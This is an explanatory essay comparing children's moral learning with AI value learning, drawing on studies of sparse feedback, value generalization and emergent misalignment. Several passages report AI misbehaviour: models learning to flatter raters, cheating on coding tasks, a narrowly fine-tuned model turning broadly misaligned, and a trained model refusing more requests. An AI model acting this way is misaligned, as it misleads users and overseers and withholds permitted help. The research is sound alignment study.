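A child can also infer rules from what other people choose to do. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a computer model of this learning. The study simulated 20 people in two groups. Each person gave some weight to their own welfare and to that of their relatives, their own group, everybody, people they exchange favours with, and a wider circle of cooperative people.

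A simulated learner observed these people's choices, such as whether to give up 8 units of welfare so that someone else could gain 12, and inferred the weights behind them. The choices were noisy, and most came from the learner's own relative and group.

The model needs less evidence because it learns people's principles instead of learning each relationship separately. To learn how much each of the 20 people cares about each of the other 19, a learner would have to estimate 380 separate numbers. With six weights per person, it has to estimate at most 120, and because members of a group tend to have similar weights, observing one member also gives evidence about the others. A learner that has seen someone favour her relatives can predict how she will treat a cousin it has not seen before.

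Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed the simulated learner's estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices. It quickly inferred the values of its relative and its own group, but its estimates for the other group remained quite uncertain. They call such evidence sparse, but it is far more than five corrections. In the preschools Nucci and Turiel visited, a child could witness at most about 3.8 moral transgressions an hour, so seeing 500 would take about 130 hours, and seeing 2,000 would take half a school year. The simulated learner's task was also easier than a child's, because it was given the exact value of each option to everyone and told who was related to whom.

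Learning what others value doesn't make the learner share their values, so the model includes a further step. The learner shifts its own weights toward those of people it cares about, starting with a caregiver. It also adjusts its weights to fit its feelings, so someone who becomes attached to a member of the other group gives more weight to outsiders generally. When a quarter of the simulated people in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, concern for everyone outweighed loyalty to relatives and group after three generations. When the attachments were mostly to people they already met often, the same change took about ten generations.

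One friendship can therefore change a person's judgments about thousands of strangers without anyone correcting those judgments. May sees something similar in Americans' attitudes toward gay people, which changed over a few decades across age groups and religious denominations. He thinks an important cause was that people already loved a child or friend who then came out.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied a related model to real judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people what a driverless car should do in a dilemma. The model predicted people's preferences accurately from limited data. This suggests that people's moral judgments share enough structure for such a model to learn them quickly, but it doesn't show that children learn this way.

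### Where the candidate rules come from

In all of these models, the researchers give the learner a short list of candidate rules or principles. Without the list, the size principle would favour absurdly narrow rules. If Leo's five corrections were for five different kinds of act, a rule that forbids exactly those five would be favoured over the 10-kind rule by 32 to 1. Partington and colleagues cite a warning by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum that a learner who treats every logically possible rule as equally plausible will never generalize.

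A nativist can reply that the six principles are the innate part. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their model to theories in which a child is born with the principles of grammar and learns only their settings. Dwyer proposed a similar theory for morality. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether the principles are innate or whether children construct them from more general concepts.

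Nichols answers that the learning procedures are general-purpose. The concepts on the list aren't specifically moral either. Leo needs the difference between causing and allowing to explain whether he knocked a glass off the table or failed to catch it, and he needs the idea of a group to sort his toys. If he builds candidate rules from concepts like these, he inherits a capacity to form concepts rather than a moral grammar. Nichols also argues that children can learn to assume that anything nobody has forbidden is allowed. A helpful teacher who lists only what is forbidden would mislead her pupil if most other things were forbidden too.

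General concepts allow far too many rules, however. Sam's blow with the spoon had eight features, including that it hurt the baby, involved touching her and happened in the kitchen. A rule could require any one or more of them, which makes 255 possible rules, and the size principle favors the one that requires all eight.

Varied corrections can shorten this list quickly. Suppose Sam pinches his sister in the garden the next morning and his mother objects. If the only features this act shares with the first are hurting her and touching her, three rules remain: don't hurt, don't touch, and don't hurt by touching. If his mother then objects when he hurts his sister's feelings from across the room, only "don't hurt" remains. Three corrections are enough to identify the rule, provided that his mother made no mistakes and Sam was keeping track of the right eight features.

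A real two-year-old could notice hundreds of features, and most of them would also be consistent with three corrections. He needs some reason to attend to his sister's pain more than to the colour of her shirt. An innate dislike of other people's distress, which both Hoffman and Prinz assume, would give him one.

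## What the comparison says about AI systems learning values

An innate dislike of other people's distress would help Sam work out why his mother objected when he hit the baby. An AI system has no such dislike unless its training supplies something that does the same job. The inference from children to AI systems therefore needs more than a count of corrections. It has five steps:

1. Children get little moral feedback.
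2. They generalize it well, so they treat people decently in situations nobody ever corrected them for.
3. So a capable learner needs few examples to learn values.
4. An AI system is a similar enough learner.
5. So a small amount of value training should be enough for an AI system, and it should generalize well.

The evidence on children is mainly relevant to the first two steps. Whether step 1 holds depends on which preference dataset is used for comparison. A child receives far less moral feedback than the largest datasets contain, but the amount is of about the same order of magnitude as the human judgments about harm in the early ones.

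Researchers have measured step 2 much less than step 1. Pope and Belrose are struck by how well parents' crude methods work, but they also say, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that many people are "selfish and anti-social when they can get away with it." Those people would fail Hoffman's test of behaving well without witnesses. A society can cope with them because other people can usually catch and restrain them. Developers can't rely on that if an AI system becomes more capable than the people checking it, so they may need a higher success rate than parents.

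Step 3 follows only if the feedback caused the learning. If Leo learned that cheating is wrong mostly from hearing his parents argue about the fence, the number of times they corrected him for cheating doesn't show how many corrections he would have needed without the argument. Step 4 is about AI systems, so no study of children can establish it. Most of the objections are to this step.

### What evolution supplies

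Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose have mixed up two explanations of why people are kind. The first is that evolved drives make people want to be kind, fit in and imitate others. The second is that parents and society gradually shape children into kind adults with rewards and punishments. Byrnes leans towards the first. Crediting parents with making their children kind sounds to him almost as absurd as crediting them with giving their children four-chambered hearts. He grants that parents can do great damage, for instance by starving a child or cutting it off from all human contact.

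To illustrate the objection, suppose a program learns Go by playing against hired people. The players affect what it learns, but its code rewards it for winning, not for copying or pleasing them, and it will exploit any weakness it finds. On this view, Sam's mother is like one of the players, and her "No!" matters to Sam only because something in his brain makes him care about her anger or the baby's crying.

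If so, the 19,000 pieces of feedback are events in the child's surroundings, and the reward signals that shape him arise in his own brain all day. Nobody has counted those signals, and there could be vastly more of them. The same comparison suggests that developers have an advantage over parents. To get the program to play cautiously, the hired players would have to lose on purpose at the right moments, whereas a developer can reward cautious play directly.

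But evolved drives can't supply all the content of a child's values, because children in Mysore and the United States disagree about stealing a ticket to get to a wedding. Byrnes's first story allows for this. The drive to fit in motivates children to learn the local rules, which they learn through feedback and exposure.

Alignment writers also disagree about whether parents succeed because they understand children's inductive biases, the tendencies to generalize in one way rather than another. For example, a father who sees his son scowl while agreeing to clean his room can predict that the cleaning will stop when the rewards do. Skeptics answer that most children come to resemble their parents whether or not the parents understand these biases, because they share genes and a home, and because children copy adults who aren't paying attention to them. The small-scale societies where adults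 rarely explain rules fit the skeptics' view better, although adults there still react to what children do.

Developers choose an AI system's reward and learning procedure, so they control much of what evolution supplies in a child, but they would still have to know which reward and procedure to choose. Byrnes guesses that the innate drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) to write down, and he says nobody knows what they are. In his view, preference training doesn't recover these drives, because it approximates what adults prefer. He compares this to learning an adult's sense of humor rather than the brain mechanism that makes babies laugh. But he doesn't conclude that preference training must fail, and says he might even agree that it captures adult preferences well.

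*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dismisses the idea that "a little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule" would make an AI moral. Its main historical example is the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which failed despite a great deal of instruction. That failure is a good reason to doubt that training can make people into whatever the trainer wants. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, which don't start with the human selfishness that the Soviet program was trying to overcome.

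### How many examples a missing bias costs

The calculation about Leo's two rules gives a way to estimate how much an innate bias is worth. Each of his corrections doubled the odds of the right rule. A learner that starts with odds of $k$ to 1 against that rule therefore needs

$$n=\log_2 k$$

corrections to reach even odds. If it started at a million to one against, it would need about 20. Lacking a child's innate biases might therefore cost an AI system only a few more examples.

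That works only if each example fits the right rule better than its rival. If every example fits both rules equally well, the odds don't change, and the learner keeps whichever rule it favored at the start.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) put nine language models in that position. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, all of which fitted both a preference for a moral value and a preference for a style. For example, the user might always pick a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. The model then had to predict whether the user would pick an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

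On average, the models went by the value 30 percent of the time and by the style 70 percent. All nine went by the value less than half the time, and larger models did so slightly less often than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below half.

Forty such choices give no more information about whether the user cares about harm or formality than five do, so the result shows what the models assumed beforehand. Sam faces a similar puzzle with the spoon, and an innate dislike of the baby's crying would push him towards the right answer. For a model that lacks this push, adding a few choices where value and style conflict would help more than adding thousands of the same type.

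The test is a limited guide to training because the models predicted a stranger's choices from examples in a prompt and were not trained on those choices. Also, a person who always picks the formal assistant may just like formality, so the models' answers were not clearly wrong.

### What a pretrained model already knows

One argument that models need little feedback doesn't depend on the comparison with children. If Millidge is right that a model learns human values in pretraining, feedback only has to point to something the model already represents. The pretraining text would then provide some of what children get from evolution.

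Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a related idea with very simple learners. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner chose from ten actions out of a set of 25 and received a reward close to the human rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

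Wynn and colleagues gave each learner a fixed table of similarities between actions, which it could not change, taken from one of several language models. Learners whose tables were closer to human judgments of similarity chose better-rated actions from the unseen 25 (a correlation of 0.63). The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between seen and unseen actions. This makes sense, because a learner penalized for stealing needs to recognize that fraud is similar.

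In a control experiment, a learner using similarities judged by people chose an action rated below 50 about 38 times in 1,000 rounds. A learner using similarities based on how many letters the descriptions contained did so about 594 times. Both received the same number of rewards from the same ratings, so the amount of feedback does not explain the difference.

During the 1,000 rounds with feedback, learners with more human-like similarity tables made slightly more immoral choices (a correlation of 0.14 on the study's main measure), so human-like similarities didn't make the learning itself safer in every respect. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

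When Wynn and colleagues gave a text version of the task to nine chat models, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice. Their developers had already trained them on human preferences, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone provides.

Knowing which acts people call cruel also doesn't make a model avoid them. It needs the same knowledge to write a convincing villain. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* makes this point about imitation in general, noting that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. Feedback therefore still has to determine which of the many characters a model can play will guide its behavior.

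### Whether training rewards the right thing

Some alignment researchers accept that a model can learn what people value, but still expect its own values to generalize badly. They think the main difficulty is not the number of examples but that training favors whatever scores best, which may not be what the trainers meant. If raters like being agreed with, they will reward flattery along with kindness, and another million ratings from the same people will reinforce the flattery. Leo would have the same problem if his parents scolded him only for hitting the baby, since he might not learn that hitting other people is also wrong.

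These researchers also think that abilities have a safeguard that values lack. If a model relies on a faulty rule of arithmetic, its programs will crash or its sums won't agree, so it has a reason to fix the mistake whatever its goal. A model that has learned to flatter gets no such errors, and it would want to stop only if it already cared more about sincerity. They therefore expect abilities to carry over to new situations further than good values do, the opposite of what Millidge expects.

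Children have something closer to that safeguard. In the middle estimate, children from the age of three get more moral feedback from other children than from their parents, and much of it comes from the child who was wronged. If Leo learns only to look kind when adults are around, Ada will still refuse to play with him. The safeguard is unreliable, since a bigger child often gets to keep the truck. But the raters in preference training usually judge answers meant for somebody else, so a model may never get feedback from the person its answer hurt.

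### Good conduct taught only in health conversations

Recent experiments test step 5 directly by training a model on good conduct in one area and checking its conduct elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes such an experiment at OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing, but for one copy they replaced 5 percent of the usual training data with conversations about health.

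A language model wrote the conversations and made them hard to answer well. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier really exists. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, such as admitting the error and not inventing another citation, and the model earned reward by meeting them. The criteria targeted traits such as truthfulness, avoiding needless risk and staying open to correction.

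The copy with the health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, and one test got significantly worse. On coding tasks designed to encourage cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best. On a test of general misalignment, the gain was 3.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

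Jagadeesh and colleagues ran another control, using conversations on twelve subjects, to test whether the conversations or the rewards made the difference. They rewarded one copy of the model for the good traits and another, trained on the same conversations, for being helpful and following instructions. The first copy improved significantly on seven of ten tests, and the second on none. This supports researchers who think that what training rewards matters more than how many examples it contains.

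The result is the best evidence so far for step 5, but it isn't clear how small the signal was, because 5 percent of a large company's training run could contain far more conversations than a child gets corrections. The model had also finished pretraining, so the experiment can't show that a learner starting from nothing would need little value training.

How far the training generalized is also debatable. The subject changed from health to coding, but training rewarded truthfulness and several of the tests measured honesty. A child who learns not to lie about biscuits and then doesn't lie about homework has generalized less than one who also stops hitting. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the tests may share underlying traits with the training data, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. Across OpenAI's models, however, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated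 (0.11 on average), which suggests that good conduct is not a single trait.

Some of the gain may come from caution, since the copy rewarded for good traits on all twelve subjects refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the ordinary copy. It still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions both copies had answered. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests.

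OpenAI says the traits are not meant to settle which values AI systems should have. Even if a small training signal affects a model's behavior broadly, people still have to decide which values to train.

### Narrow training that spreads harm

A small amount of training can also spread bad behavior. Betley and colleagues first showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

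The datasets can be quite small. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments with 4,100 training examples for each combination of subject and task. Each set has a good and a bad version that differ only in the responses. By the middle estimate, parents correct a child over harm slightly more than 4,100 times between the child's first and third birthdays. A training example differs from a correction, though, because it gives the model a complete answer to copy.

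Training on 4,100 examples doesn't always have this effect. If it did, step 5 would look stronger, though the effect would be alarming as well as encouraging. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more prone to it, and it appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When they repeated the test with medical training data, stopping earlier avoided the spread to untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't predict how far a lesson will spread.

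Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow training. From this they could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be after the training. Here too, differences between learners matter as much as differences in what they are taught.

Researchers disagree about why the effect happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character that the model could already play, the model may pick up the intent that the examples imply, or the training process itself may be the cause. The first explanation would fit the argument that models need little feedback, since a few thousand examples could be enough to select a character from pretraining but far too few to build one. It would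 also make the model different from Sam, who doesn't already have a fully formed villainous character to strengthen.

The damage seems easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. This helps developers who have accidentally trained a model badly, but if so little training can change a model's conduct, someone else could make a well-behaved model behave badly just as easily.

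Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell for a model without reinforcement learning and for one rewarded for good traits.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Rewarded for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |
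| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the harm spread much less in the model that had been rewarded for good conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison is flawed because the other model had no reinforcement learning at all. The resistance might therefore come from a long run of reinforcement learning of any kind, and not from rewards for good conduct.
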